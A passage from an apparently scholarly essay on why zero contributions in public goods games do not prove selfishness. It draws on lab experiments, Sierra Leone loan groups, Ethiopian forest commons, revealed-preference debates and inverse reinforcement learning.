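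In the groups in that experiment that had neither tool, contributions declined at first, as usual, but recovered about halfway through before falling again, even though nobody had restarted the game or changed its rules. Perhaps some players tried to revive cooperation on their own initiative, as the players in Andreoni's experiment had tried to establish it.

Other kinds of threat also work. In the remaining treatment of *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game*, groups faced elimination from the game, and average contributions stayed above 80 percent of the endowment throughout the first ten rounds. In the other treatments, contributions began at just under half of the endowment and then declined. The elimination treatment was also the only one without a restart effect, meaning that contributions did not rise when a new game began.

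Contribution figures don't include the costs of punishment. Chaudhuri notes that free riders sometimes punish cooperators, often because they expect cooperators to punish them, and that the money spent on punishing can cancel out the gains from cooperation. He cites a study in which messages encouraging people to contribute, combined with restarts, sustained cooperation over 30 rounds and left groups better off than punishment did.

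### Loan groups in Sierra Leone

In laboratory experiments, restarts come minutes after cooperation declines, and the sums at stake are small. Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026), in *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, looked for the same pattern over five years among people borrowing for small businesses in Sierra Leone. Their records cover 1,589 groups with 7,108 members, 73 percent of them women.

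Each group, typically of five people, took out a loan together and repaid it in monthly instalments over six to twelve months. Members received equal shares, worth roughly $50 to $520 each, and a typical instalment was about a quarter of a borrower's expected monthly profits. A group that repaid in full and mostly on time could get another loan, usually a larger one, but if it failed to repay in full, every member lost access to future credit. The lender recorded only what the group paid, so members had to settle among themselves who had paid too little.

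This is a threshold game, so a borrower can gain by paying if her share completes the repayment and secures the next loan. But borrowers are also tempted to pay a bit less than their share and leave the others to make up the difference. At least one person had done so in 91 percent of the groups where Sabin and colleagues interviewed members.

Sabin and colleagues measured cooperation by the share of each instalment that a group paid within 30 days and by how promptly the group made a payment of any size. They scored promptness from 100 (on time) to 0 (no payment within 30 days). The table gives the average changes, in percentage points, for groups that took out another loan.

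| | From one month to the next within a loan | From the end of one loan to the start of the next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the instalment paid | −0.6 | +4.2 |
| Promptness of first payment | −1.0 | +2.9 |

The declines are steeper when the data include groups that failed. In those data, the share paid fell by about 2.2 points a month, controlling for the loan and the season.

Before each new loan, staff met the group and reminded members of their responsibilities and of what they stood to lose. Sabin and colleagues think these reminders revived people's motivation, which then faded over the following months. Borrowers described members of their groups as "relaxed", "lethargic" and "tired of paying", and one complained that some would rather buy clothes. A staff member said that people who had begun to slow down would catch up again after a reminder.

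On this account, the borrowers stopped paying because they didn't sustain their commitment to repay. They hadn't learned to be selfish, and they could stop without being pessimistic about the others. Stopping was often against their own long-term interests, since a group that repays most of a loan and then stops loses its credit despite the money it has already repaid.

Sabin and colleagues prefer this explanation to the usual ones, learning and strategic behavior, for several reasons. Learning should carry over from one loan to the next, so borrowers who had learned how the scheme worked during their first loan shouldn't have started paying better again at the beginning of the second, third and fourth. Strategic borrowers who planned to default would have done best to pay nothing from the start. The lender set no limit on the number of loans, so there was no known last round. Payments also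 often improved in the final months of a loan, when a strategic decline should have been at its worst.

There are good arguments against the most obvious alternative explanation, lack of money. Groups had to keep part of each loan in a savings account for emergencies, and those that defaulted rarely drew on it. Interviewees described groups that kept paying through a house fire, a theft and unexpected medical bills but struggled when a member became uncooperative. The promptness measure also counts tiny payments, and the lender accepted as little as 5 percent of an instalment. Still, borrowers have fresh cash when the first payment on a new loan falls due, which probably makes some people quicker to pay.

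Pessimism is harder to rule out, because nobody asked borrowers each month what they expected from the others. Chaudhuri's students became more optimistic when their game restarted, and the borrowers may have too, especially after a meeting where everybody heard the same reminder. Sabin and colleagues suggest that members who noticed others slacking may have lost some of their own motivation, as conditional cooperators would. In 9 percent of the interviewed groups, one member's refusal to pay led to a series of other refusals.

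New loans also changed groups' incentives and sometimes their membership, as well as people's state of mind. Late payments count against a group when it applies for its next loan, so a group that has already paid late several times has less to lose by doing it again. A new loan gives the group a clean record. From one loan to the next, 81 percent of groups stayed the same size and 18 percent became smaller, most often by removing a member who hadn't paid. In those smaller groups, some of the recovery may come from the change in membership.

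With each new loan, repayment recovered more at the start but then declined faster. The monthly fall in the share paid grew by about 0.3 points per additional loan in the full data, and by about 0.8 points among the 197 groups that received five loans. Sabin and colleagues think borrowers got used to the reminders, as people do with any repeated signal.

Selection could produce part of this acceleration. A group had to repay its first four loans reasonably well to receive a fifth, but no such condition applied to the fifth. We would expect the last loan in the data to look worse than the earlier ones even if nobody's motivation faded any faster. Sabin and colleagues also examined groups that completed each loan and continued to another. These groups also declined and recovered on average, so selection can't explain the basic pattern. It is less clear whether selection explains much of the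 acceleration.

The lender's records don't show individual contributions, and the interviews only partly fill this gap. In 63 percent of the groups, members had missed at least one payment and later contributed again during the same loan. In 17 percent, someone had stopped for good while the rest carried on. Borrowers gave many reasons for paying their own share, including wanting another loan, fear of embarrassment and loyalty to the group. They explained covering someone else's share almost entirely by obligation and concern for the others. If those motives fade sooner than self-interest, members will stop covering for each other before they stop paying their own shares, and groups will start to fail once a few members fall behind.

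### Forest groups in Ethiopia

Some communities keep cooperation going for years without a lender to restart it. Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld (2010), in *Conditional cooperation and costly monitoring explain success in forest commons management*, studied 49 groups in Ethiopia that manage shared forests. A shared forest poses a similar problem to a public good because each user gains by taking more wood, while everyone shares the damage. Rustagi and colleagues used an experiment to measure how many members of each group were conditional cooperators, and compared this with the state of the group's forest.

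Groups with a larger share of conditional cooperators had forests in better condition. They also spent more time monitoring, which is a burden on the people who do it and makes breaking the rules riskier for others. This suggests that conditional cooperators protect a forest partly by changing everyone's incentives, as punishment does in the laboratory, and not just by limiting their own use of it as long as others do the same.

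The comparison is valuable because it connects people's choices in a game to something they depend on outside it. But conditional cooperators weren't randomly assigned to forests. People whose forest is thriving have seen cooperation succeed, which may make them answer more cooperatively in an experiment. Good leadership or a remote location could also produce both healthy trees and trusting neighbours. And because the study compares different groups instead of following the same ones through a decline and a recovery, we can't tell whether conditional cooperators rescued forests that others had begun to overuse or lived where overuse had never taken hold.

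## Does contributing nothing show that a person is selfish?

Contributing nothing does not by itself show that a person is selfish. A selfish person who understands the game gives nothing, but so might someone who would have given more if they had expected more from the others. Most records of contributions don't let us distinguish the two, because they include no restart, regrouping or change in the rules. They show only what each person gave, which late in a game is often nothing.

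### Why a zero has several explanations

A contribution is a schedule evaluated at a belief:

gᵢ = aᵢ(bᵢ).

Here bᵢ is the average that player i expects the others to contribute, and aᵢ is her contribution schedule. An observer usually sees her contribution, gᵢ, but not her schedule or her belief. Different combinations of schedule and belief can produce the same contribution, which statisticians call an identification problem.

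| Schedule | Beliefs at which the player contributes nothing |
| --- | --- |
| Zero in every row | Any belief from 0 to 20 |
| Matches the others exactly | 0 |
| Gives nothing until the others average more than 6 tokens, then gives half | 0 to 6 |
| Triangle contributor who matches up to 8 tokens and returns to zero at 20 | 0 and 20 |
| At least one token in every row | None |

Contributing nothing rules out the last row. It also rules out an altruist who understands the payoffs and values another player's point more than half as much as her own, since she would contribute everything whatever she expected others to do. But it doesn't show whether the player is a free-rider type or a conditional cooperator who expects others to contribute nothing.

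Weber, Weisel and Gächter (2018) point out in *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* that someone who is willing to return others' cooperation but expects none may behave just like someone who wouldn't cooperate even if others did.

More rounds reveal more about a player's preferences only if her beliefs vary. If she expects others to contribute 10 tokens at first and 2 at the end, we can see roughly how she responds to beliefs between 2 and 10. But a player who always expects others to contribute nothing could contribute zero for a hundred rounds, and we would still know only how she responds to that one belief. An algorithm that infers people's rewards from their behaviour has the same problem.

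Confusion can also make a selfish player's contribution depend on his beliefs. Suppose he mistakes the game for a threshold game and expects the group to fall short. He contributes nothing because he is both selfish and pessimistic, and he might contribute if he expected more from the others.

### How likely is it that a free rider is a free-rider type?

Even when we can't tell which explanation is true of one person, we can ask which is more probable. Take the shares that Fischbacher and Gächter found in Zurich, where 23 percent of students were free-rider types and 55 percent were conditional cooperators. The rest of the calculation uses made-up but plausible assumptions:

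- Free-rider types always contribute nothing.
- In an early round, 10 percent of conditional cooperators contribute nothing.
- In a late round, 60 percent of them do.
- We ignore the remaining 22 percent of people, who are neither type.

If z is the share of conditional cooperators who contribute nothing, Bayes' rule gives

P(free-rider type, given a zero) = 0.23 / (0.23 + 0.55 × z).

In a population of 1,000, this amounts to counting people.

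| | Free-rider types giving zero | Conditional cooperators giving zero | Chance that a zero comes from a free-rider type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early round | 230 | 55 | 81% |
| Late round | 230 | 330 | 41% |

Before we see any contribution, the chance that a person is selfish is 29 percent (230 out of 780). An early contribution of zero raises that chance a lot, but a late one raises it by only 12 points, because by then most conditional cooperators are contributing nothing too. If the people we left out contribute nothing as often as conditional cooperators do, the chance falls to 75 percent after an early zero and 33 percent after a late one.

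We can check the early figure of 81 percent against data from Weber and colleagues, who classified students in Nottingham by their schedules and then had some of them play an ordinary one-shot game. Of the 27 free-rider types, 78 percent contributed nothing, as did 24 percent of the 41 conditional cooperators. That is about 21 and 10 people, so roughly 68 percent of those who contributed nothing were free-rider types. Applying the same two rates to the Zurich shares gives 58 percent. So 81 percent is probably too high even for people with no experience of the game.

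Treating each further zero as independent evidence would also be a mistake. Suppose someone contributes nothing in five late rounds. If every conditional cooperator had an independent 60 percent chance of giving nothing in each round, only 8 percent of them would do so five times in a row, and the chance that this person is a free-rider type would rise to 84 percent. But if the same 60 percent of conditional cooperators have stopped contributing permanently, we learn no more from five zeros than from one, and the chance stays at 41 percent. The second calculation is probably closer to the truth, because beliefs carry over from round to round.

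Looking for people who never contribute also misses some free-rider types. Fischbacher and Gächter report that 14 percent of their students contributed nothing in all ten rounds. Even if all of these students were free-rider types, about four in ten free-rider types must have contributed at least once.

### The opposite mistake

Neither a zero nor a positive contribution proves whether a person is selfish. Most people in Burton-Chellew and colleagues' experiment also contributed when playing with computers, which gained nothing from it. The researchers argue that a contribution reveals a concern for others only if the person understands the game and is acting on their preferences.

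A selfish player who understands the game perfectly may also contribute to encourage the others or to avoid punishment. When Weber and colleagues let players punish each other after a one-shot game, the free-rider types' average contribution rose almost to the conditional cooperators' level. According to their supplement, 41 percent of free-rider types contributed something under the threat of punishment, compared with 19 percent without it, and it is unlikely that they had become more generous.

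Not every free rider is a disappointed cooperator. In Weber and colleagues' two studies, 27 and 28 percent of participants entered zero in all 21 rows, including the row in which the others give everything, where pessimism can't explain a zero. The free-rider types who played without punishment expected others to contribute 3.3 tokens, compared with 8.2 for the conditional cooperators, but they contributed significantly less than the 3.3 they expected.

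### Is a free-rider type selfish?

Even 21 contributions of zero show only that a person won't pay to help the others in this game at this price. A selfish person also wouldn't pay to hurt anyone in a one-shot game, because there are no later rounds in which the target could behave better.

Weber and colleagues tested this by letting players buy punishment points after seeing what each group member had contributed. In the first study, each point cost the buyer one unit of money and the target two. In the second, a random draw determined whether each point took three units from the target or only one. When a point takes only one unit, punishing can't narrow the gap between the two players' earnings, so a dislike of earning less than others is no reason to punish.

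| Cost to the target per unit spent | Free-rider types who punished a lower contributor | Conditional cooperators who did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 57% | 44% |
| 3 | 71% | 60% |
| 1 | 39% | 29% |

None of the differences between the types is significant, and Weber and colleagues conclude that selfishness doesn't extend to punishment.

The free-rider percentages come from very few people (4 of 7, 12 of 17 and 9 of 23). They also leave out the free-rider types who kept everything despite the threat of punishment, because nobody could contribute less than they did. Those people may be the most selfish ones. Of all 98 free-rider types who could punish, about a quarter paid to punish someone who had contributed less than they had. This shows that some people who enter zero in every row care about more than money, but not that most of them do.

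The motive for punishing others needn't be admirable either. Free-rider types spent more on punishment when they were angrier, but also when they were more envious or jealous. Among conditional cooperators, envy and jealousy had no significant relationship with punishment. Weber and colleagues suggest that some people are willing to exploit others, "but nobody likes being exploited". On that view, contributing nothing shows a willingness to exploit others only when a person expects them to contribute. Someone who expects others to give nothing is refusing to be exploited, as both types do.

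### Can we read preferences from choices?

Economists have long inferred people's preferences from their choices. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, traces this practice to Paul Samuelson, who in 1938 tried to rid economics of unobservable concepts such as utility. He wanted to derive the theory of consumer demand from restrictions on choices alone. In the strongest form of revealed preference theory, a preference is just a pattern in a person's choices.

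In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) objects that this approach can make everybody selfish by definition. If you choose x when you could have had y, the theorist says you have revealed a preference for x and gives x a higher utility than y. As long as your choices are consistent, you will appear to maximise your own utility, whether you are an egoist or an altruist. In a public goods game, "she contributed nothing because she preferred to" is true of both a free-rider type and a disappointed cooperator.

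Sen objects that the approach presumes "both too little and too much". It presumes too little because choices aren't the only evidence of what people prefer, and too much because a choice may be a compromise between several considerations, of which the person's own welfare is only one. He had already made this argument in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973).

A player with consistent, unchanged preferences can also change her contribution because her beliefs change. Suppose a perfect matcher contributes 12 tokens in the first round, when she expects others to contribute 12, and nothing in the tenth, when she expects them to contribute nothing, under the same rules. A theorist who looks only at her choices has to say that she is inconsistent or that her preferences have changed, and Sen notes that the two are hard to tell apart when time has passed.

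In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, Daniel Hausman (2000) argues that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference because they can't avoid referring to people's subjective states, including their beliefs. He thinks games show this especially clearly. A player in a public goods game chooses how many tokens to contribute, rather than an outcome. She can't choose between earning 44 points while three others contribute everything and earning 32 by contributing everything too, unless she knows what the others are doing. The outcome she thinks she is choosing depends on what she expects them to do.

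Beck gives a simpler example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma. Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado. Anyone who infers that Sam likes eating wasabi by the spoonful will make bad predictions about what Sam does next. If a player contributes nothing because she expects others to contribute little, a researcher who concludes that she is unwilling to cooperate makes the same kind of error, and will be surprised when she contributes after the game restarts.

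Observed choices are often compatible with many combinations of preferences and expectations. For this reason, the econometrician Charles Manski argued in *Measuring Expectations* (2004) that economists should ask people for their expectations, expressed as probabilities, instead of assuming them.

A player's decision can depend on how likely she thinks free riding is, which can't be seen from the average contribution she expects. The inequity-averse player from earlier thinks the other three will probably contribute 10 tokens each, but fears that one of them may free ride. She contributes 10 tokens if she thinks there is a 70 percent chance that nobody free rides, and nothing if she thinks the chance is 60 percent. The average contribution she expects only falls from 9 tokens to about 8.7. If a researcher asked only for that average in the 60 percent case, she would look like someone who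 expects a lot from others and gives nothing back, whereas asking for probabilities would show that she doubts one of them.

### The best case for relying on choices

Choices in an experiment have an advantage over what people say about themselves, because the choices cost money. Anyone who contributes nothing can claim to be a disappointed cooperator, and if researchers always accepted that explanation, no behaviour would count as evidence of selfishness.

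Fischbacher and Gächter conclude that after enough rounds all types behave as if they wanted only money, although only a minority do. Someone predicting how much the same group will contribute in the next round can therefore ignore motives. But motives matter for predicting behavior under new conditions, such as after a restart, and economists often estimate preferences to make such predictions.

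The strongest philosophical defence of inferring preferences from choices is Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020). It argues that theorists need beliefs only to describe the options a person is choosing between, and can still treat the preference itself as a matter of behaviour. On this account, a pessimist is choosing whether to contribute or keep her tokens while the others give nothing. If she contributes nothing, she reveals a preference for keeping her tokens in that situation, but not what she would choose if the others contributed.

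This is a good defence, but it supports collecting more kinds of choices, not drawing more conclusions from a single contribution of zero. A contribution schedule is a set of 21 choices, each conditional on what the others contribute, so a revealed preference theorist can accept it as evidence. To explain an ordinary contribution with the schedule, a researcher still needs to know what the player expected the others to contribute at the time.

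In *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, Vredenburgh (2020) answers a different objection, that a pattern of choices can't explain the choices that make it up. She replies that an explanation can work by bringing many separate facts under one pattern, without naming a cause. A schedule of what a person would give at each level of giving by others can do this for a conditional cooperator whose ten contributions fall from 12 tokens to zero. But unless we also know what the cooperator expected others to give, the ten contributions look like ten different preferences.

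Wang and colleagues also defend the assumption that choices reveal motivations, but their evidence is about whether players misunderstand the game. Even if every player understood the payoffs, we still couldn't tell from a contribution of zero what that player expected others to contribute.

### Is it selfish to cooperate only if others do?

If the other three players contribute 20 tokens each, a perfect matcher also contributes 20, giving up the 12 points she would have gained by free riding. A selfish player would contribute nothing. If the others contribute nothing, both the matcher and the selfish player keep their tokens. The two behave differently only in the first situation, which no longer occurs by the end of a typical game.

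The matcher's refusal to contribute in the second situation does show that her concern for others is limited. If she cared more than half as much about their points as about her own, she would contribute even when nobody else did.

Most conditional cooperators also give less than the others when the others do contribute. If the others give 10 tokens each, a player who contributes 5 earns 29 points. She would have earned 32 by contributing nothing and 26 by matching them, so she gives up 3 points, half of what she would lose by matching. It seems fair to call her choice partly selfish, or at least less generous than matching.

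Contributing only when others do protects a player's earnings, but that alone doesn't make the condition selfish. Someone who won't contribute alone may object to unequal shares, or may think that nobody has a duty to contribute when the others don't. These reasons concern how the group divides the burden, and they lead her to contribute when the others do, which a purely selfish reason wouldn't.

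### Can pessimism be an excuse?

So far, we have assumed that people form their beliefs honestly and then decide what to do. But a player who would feel bad about exploiting generous partners has a motive to believe that they aren't generous. If she can persuade herself that they will contribute nothing, she can keep her tokens and still think of herself as fair.

Rafael Di Tella, Ricardo Perez-Truglia and colleagues found evidence in *Conveniently Upset* (2015) that the temptation to take more can make people more cynical. In their game, one player could take tokens from a second player, and the second player could accept a side payment that reduced the total to be shared. The experimenters let some people take more tokens than others. Those who could take more did, and they were more likely to think that the other player had behaved unfairly. Because the experimenters set the limit at random,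 this difference in beliefs can't have come from differences in character.

That game isn't a public goods game, and the evidence from public goods games is weaker. In Weber and colleagues' game without punishment, the players whom the researchers could classify contributed about 5.2 tokens on average. Free-rider types expected an average of 3.3, which could have given them an excuse to keep their own tokens. But the conditional cooperators expected 8.2, a larger error, and their optimism gave them no such excuse. The false consensus effect explains both errors, since each type expected others to behave more as they did themselves. Free-rider types also have less use for an excuse, because they had already written down that they would contribute nothing even if others gave everything.

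In Struwe and colleagues' games, people's expectations of what others would contribute hardly changed when contributing became cheaper. If people used pessimism as an excuse for not contributing, they should have been less pessimistic when contributing cost them less. Players in Zurich and Bari were also too optimistic about others on average, which is hard to reconcile with widespread self-serving pessimism. Some individuals may still deceive themselves without it showing in the averages.

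A convenient pessimist cares enough about fairness, or about seeing herself as fair, to need a reason for keeping her tokens, and she finds one in the belief that others will contribute little. If she learned for certain that the others had contributed, she would lose that reason and might contribute too, whereas a free-rider type would still keep everything.

### Which observations would separate the explanations?

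The best evidence of why someone contributed nothing is how much she contributes once she knows what others contribute. The table ranks four observations by how well they distinguish people who are unwilling to contribute from people who expect others to give little.

| Observation | What another zero would show | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice under a guarantee that others contribute | She is unwilling at that level of contributions | A reciprocator may not respond if nobody chose to be kind |
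| Choice after seeing others contribute | The same | Impossible where others have stopped contributing |
| Contribution schedule | She is unwilling at each level where she enters zero | The form may prompt people to vary their answers |
| Reported belief | She is unwilling, if she expected a lot | A low belief is compatible with both explanations |

To provide the guarantee, an experimenter could fix the other three contributions at 10 tokens each, tell the player, and pay real people accordingly. Ten is better than 20 because triangle contributors return to giving nothing when the others give everything. The experimenter can offer the guarantee to anyone, including people in groups where cooperation has collapsed, and it removes pessimism about the others, whether sincere or self-serving. The weakness in the table is probably minor, since students in Katuščák and Miklánek's study matched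 contributions drawn by a computer almost as often as ones that people had chosen.

Shen and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma came close to this test. When people knew that their partner would always cooperate, they defected only about a fifth less often. Most of the remaining defections can't have come from pessimism, unless people didn't believe what the experimenters told them.

Second movers in a sequential game also know what they are responding to, which is another player's real choice to cooperate. But when people can only give everything or nothing, they can look less willing to cooperate than they are, as may have happened with Eichenseer and Moser's online workers.

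Schedules record what a person would contribute at every level of the others' average contribution, so they can identify a triangle contributor or someone who starts to contribute only when that average exceeds 6 tokens. They are weaker evidence than the live choices because any one row is unlikely to count and people don't always follow their schedules. Weber and colleagues report that 66 percent of conditional cooperators in the game without punishment contributed within two tokens of the amount predicted from their schedule and belief. The format is less of a worry for free-rider types, since they enter 21 zeros despite any encouragement to vary their answers.

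None of these three observations can show that a *positive* contribution comes from concern for others. To show that, the researcher must also check whether the person would give as much to computers, which gain nothing.

Reported beliefs come last because they help mainly when they are high. In the late round of the Bayesian example, suppose that all conditional cooperators who contribute nothing expect little from the others, and that 70 percent of free-rider types do too. If a player who contributes nothing reports a low belief, the chance that she is a free-rider type falls only from 41 to 33 percent. If she reports a high belief, she must be a free-rider type, because under these assumptions a conditional cooperator with that belief would have contributed something.

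## What would a model trained on contribution records conclude about people's values?

When a contribution of zero has several possible explanations, an experimenter can ask the player what she expects the others to contribute, or guarantee what they will contribute. A model trained on existing records usually has only the contributions, so its predictions for new situations depend on what its designers assumed about the players.

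Programs can learn from such records in two ways. In imitation learning, a program learns to reproduce what people do in each situation. In inverse reinforcement learning, it uses people's behaviour to estimate the reward they seem to be pursuing. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a programmer supplies the reward and the program learns by trial and error how to earn more of it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces the method to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, and shows that it closely resembles an older method in economics for estimating preferences from a series of choices.

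Estimating a reward makes it possible to predict behaviour in new conditions. Rawat and Rust describe how researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. Economists also used Danish car owners' choices under very high car taxes to estimate what the owners want, then predicted what they would do under tax rates that Denmark had hardly tried.

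A model can often predict the next round of a public goods game by imitating past behavior, since someone who has contributed nothing for three rounds will probably contribute nothing again. It can even predict the effect of a change if the records contain enough similar changes. For example, if a player matched generous partners in the first round, the model might correctly predict that she would match generous partners again. But if she has never had generous partners, the model has no such behavior to imitate, and its prediction depends on what its designers assumed she wants.

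### A conditional cooperator who seems to lose her altruism

Suppose the designers assume that each player cares about her own money and puts a fixed weight, w, on every point the others earn. Contributing a token in the standard game is then worth 1.2 × w − 0.6 points to her, as it was to the altruist described earlier, so she gains from it only if w is above 0.5.

Taken literally, such a player contributes either 20 tokens or none. To allow for the amounts in between, researchers usually assume that people choose better options more often, but not always. The probability of contributing g tokens is then proportional to

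exp[(1.2 × w − 0.6) × g / σ],

where σ measures how noisy the choices are. I set σ to one point here. With a w of 0.5, all 21 possible contributions are equally likely and the average is 10. A higher weight raises the average and a lower one reduces it. The best-fitting weight is the one that makes the predicted average equal to what the player actually contributed.

A perfect matcher contributes exactly what she expects from the others. In this example, she expects 12 tokens in the first round and fewer as the game goes on. Fitting the weight separately to four of her rounds gives these results.

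| Round | What she expects and contributes | Best-fitting weight on others' earnings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 1 | −0.08 |

Her contribution schedule is the same in every round, but she appears to start out caring about others more than half as much as she cares about herself and to end up slightly spiteful. If she had contributed nothing in round ten, no weight on others' payoffs would fit best, because a more negative one would always fit better.

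Less noise (a smaller σ) would bring all the weights closer to 0.5 and more noise would spread them out, but they would still fall as her contributions fell. Fitting one weight to all four rounds gives about 0.38 and treats her early generosity and later restraint as random variation.

The error arises because the formula leaves out her beliefs, so it can account for a drop in her contributions only as weaker altruism or noise.

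### Adding beliefs

A better model would assume that she contributes a fixed share of what she expects the others to contribute. But if the record shows only that she contributed 2 tokens in round seven, researchers have to guess what she expected. The table shows what several models predict if the other three players are then certain to contribute 10 tokens each.

| Model | Belief in round seven | Estimate | Predicted contribution under the guarantee |
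| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed weight on others' earnings | Not included | Weight of 0.16 | 2 on average |
| Share of belief, high guess | 10 | Gives 20% of what she expects | 2 |
| Share of belief, middling guess | 4 | Gives 50% | 5 |
| Share of belief, her own report | 2 | Gives 100% | 10 |

All four models account for the 2 tokens she contributed in round seven, so we can't tell from that contribution which model is right. Only the model that includes her reported belief correctly predicts that she would contribute 10 tokens under the guarantee.

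Researchers who can see the whole game can infer players' beliefs by assuming "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs match what tends to happen. Economists often make this assumption, but Rawat and Rust call it a strong one, and in public goods games it can make people look more cooperative than they are. In any group, players' average contribution is the same as the average contribution of their partners. If we assume that players correctly expected what their partners gave, they will therefore appear, on average, to contribute 100 percent of what they expect.

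The players in Bari who saw their results contributed 24 percent of their endowment but expected 33 percent from their partners, so they gave about 73 percent of what they expected. If their partners were certain to contribute half of their endowments, a model that assumed the players' beliefs were correct would predict contributions of 50 percent, while a model using their reported beliefs would predict 36 percent.

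Reported beliefs can mislead too, because people partly project their own choices onto others. Suppose a guarantee led a player to expect others to contribute 5 lab dollars more. A model trained on the correlation in Smith's data (0.77) would predict that she would contribute 3.9 more, while one using his causal estimate (0.39) would predict about 2 more.

### What can behaviour identify?

Collecting more records of the same kind might not solve these problems. Rawat and Rust explain that different combinations of rewards, patience and beliefs can produce exactly the same behaviour. These beliefs include everything people expect to follow from their actions, such as how the group will respond to a contribution.

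Suppose we describe each round by the others' average contribution in the previous round, as a whole number from 0 to 20, and the player can contribute any whole number from 0 to 20. A complete record of her behaviour would give us 420 independent probabilities, but by Rawat and Rust's count, her rewards, beliefs and patience involve 9,682 unknowns. Researchers can estimate these unknowns only by making assumptions that greatly reduce their number.

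Some ambiguity about a player's values remains even if we know all her beliefs. Suppose two players in fixed groups decide each round whether to contribute one token, at a net cost of 0.6 points. Contributing makes the group 10 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the next round. The first player wants only money. The second also wants money, but she gets one point's worth of pleasure from contributing and loses 10 points' worth whenever a round begins with a cooperative group.

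The two players will behave identically if another round always follows and both value it as much as the current one. An expected loss of 10 percent of 10 points in the next round exactly cancels the second player's extra pleasure now. But in a one-shot game, the first player will keep her token and the second will contribute hers. The second player's preferences are strange, but we can't rule them out from her behaviour in the fixed group.

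*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general result that, without further assumptions, we can identify the reward only up to adjustments of this kind, however much behaviour we observe. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the reward can take any value in situations that never occur in the observed behaviour. If a player's partners never contribute much, her record can't show how much she would value cooperating with generous ones.

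Observing a player under different rules can help identify her preferences. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Haoyang Cao and colleagues that two environments can be enough to identify a reward, up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in each. The proof assumes that we know how the person makes decisions. A guarantee applies the same logic by changing what a player can expect from the others without changing her preferences.

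Researchers can also assume they know the reward and estimate beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe a study in which researchers assumed that professional tennis players wanted to win, and estimated how the players thought their choice of serve affected their chances. That assumption is reasonable in tennis, but in a public goods game we are trying to find out what the players want.

Some recent papers look for less than the exact reward. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) asks what actions remain possible when we are unsure how an agent understands its environment. For the player who gave 2 tokens in round seven, the guarantee would justify predicting only a range, from 2 to 10 tokens. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks for a reward that approximately reproduces how players respond to each other, even if it isn't their true reward. It finds that observing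 a single fixed pair of strategies may not be enough to find even such an approximate reward.

### When we don't know how rational people are

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a deeper problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward, which is what she wants, and a planner, which turns that reward into behaviour and includes all her reasoning and mistakes. They prove that any reward is compatible with any behaviour if we are free to choose the planner.

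A player who contributes nothing in every round may want money and know how to get it. She might instead want to lose as much money as possible but always choose the worst way to do it. Or she might want nothing and keep her tokens out of habit. All three explanations fit her behaviour perfectly, and unlike the earlier ambiguities, this one may remain even if we observe her in more environments.

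Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help identify a person's values. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and planner together. A program describing someone who wants to do whatever she does is little longer than a description of her behaviour. A realistic account of human mistakes is much longer, because it has to specify when people make each mistake and how large it is. Reversing both the reward and the planner produces an explanation of about the same length, but with the opposite values.

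A program that acts on the wrong explanation could do serious harm. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to show that, if we assume nothing about how people plan, whatever a program does could be at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake. They conclude that researchers need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They think people must share such assumptions, because we often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

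Researchers may still be able to learn about people's values, because any sensible researcher starts with some assumptions. But the dispute over confusion shows that the problem is practical as well as philosophical. Even if players were guaranteed that the others would contribute 10 tokens each, a fair-minded matcher and a selfish player who mistakenly thinks matching makes her money might both contribute 10, so researchers couldn't tell them apart.

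*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning how rewards and behaviour are related by collecting behaviour on tasks where researchers already know the reward. Some public goods experiments come close to this. Burton-Chellew and West collected games with a marginal return above 1, in which contributing everything was best for everyone. Players began by contributing only 66 percent. If we ignore spite, the shortfall roughly measures how far people depart from the best choice. To use it in the standard game, we would still have to assume that people make similar mistakes in both kinds of game.

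### Estimating intentions from 50,390 decisions

Hausladen and colleagues applied inverse reinforcement learning to records of people playing public goods games for 7, 10, 20 or 30 rounds. Earlier researchers had usually started with known types, such as free riders and conditional cooperators, and put up to 32 percent of players in a leftover category. Hausladen and colleagues wanted to estimate the rewards from the data and see whether the leftover players followed a pattern too.

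They first grouped players by the shape of their contributions over time, using dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses the time axis so that similar movements line up. Someone who drops from 20 tokens to zero in round three then counts as similar to someone who does the same in round seven, although a round-by-round comparison would treat them as very different. They compared players on both their own contributions and those of the rest of their group.

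The ten-round games produced six clusters. One contained persistent free riders and two contained people who kept contributing a lot, either in cooperative groups or despite unfavourable conditions. People in a fourth cluster contributed a lot at first and then stopped abruptly, while those in a fifth reduced their contributions more gradually. The sixth contained the "Switchers", who moved back and forth between high and low contributions.

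Hausladen and colleagues used inverse Q-learning to interpret the clusters. In Q-learning, a program keeps a value for each action in each situation. Here the situation is the others' average contribution, and the action is the player's own contribution. After each round, the program adjusts the value of its latest action towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation. Inverse Q-learning starts with a person's choices and searches for the reward that would make such a program most likely to choose the same way.

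Their version lets a player switch between several rewards, which they call intentions. It estimates how likely a player is to switch in each round and which intention she was probably following. Predictions on test data improved most when they went from one intention to two, so they used two and interpreted them as cooperative and defecting.

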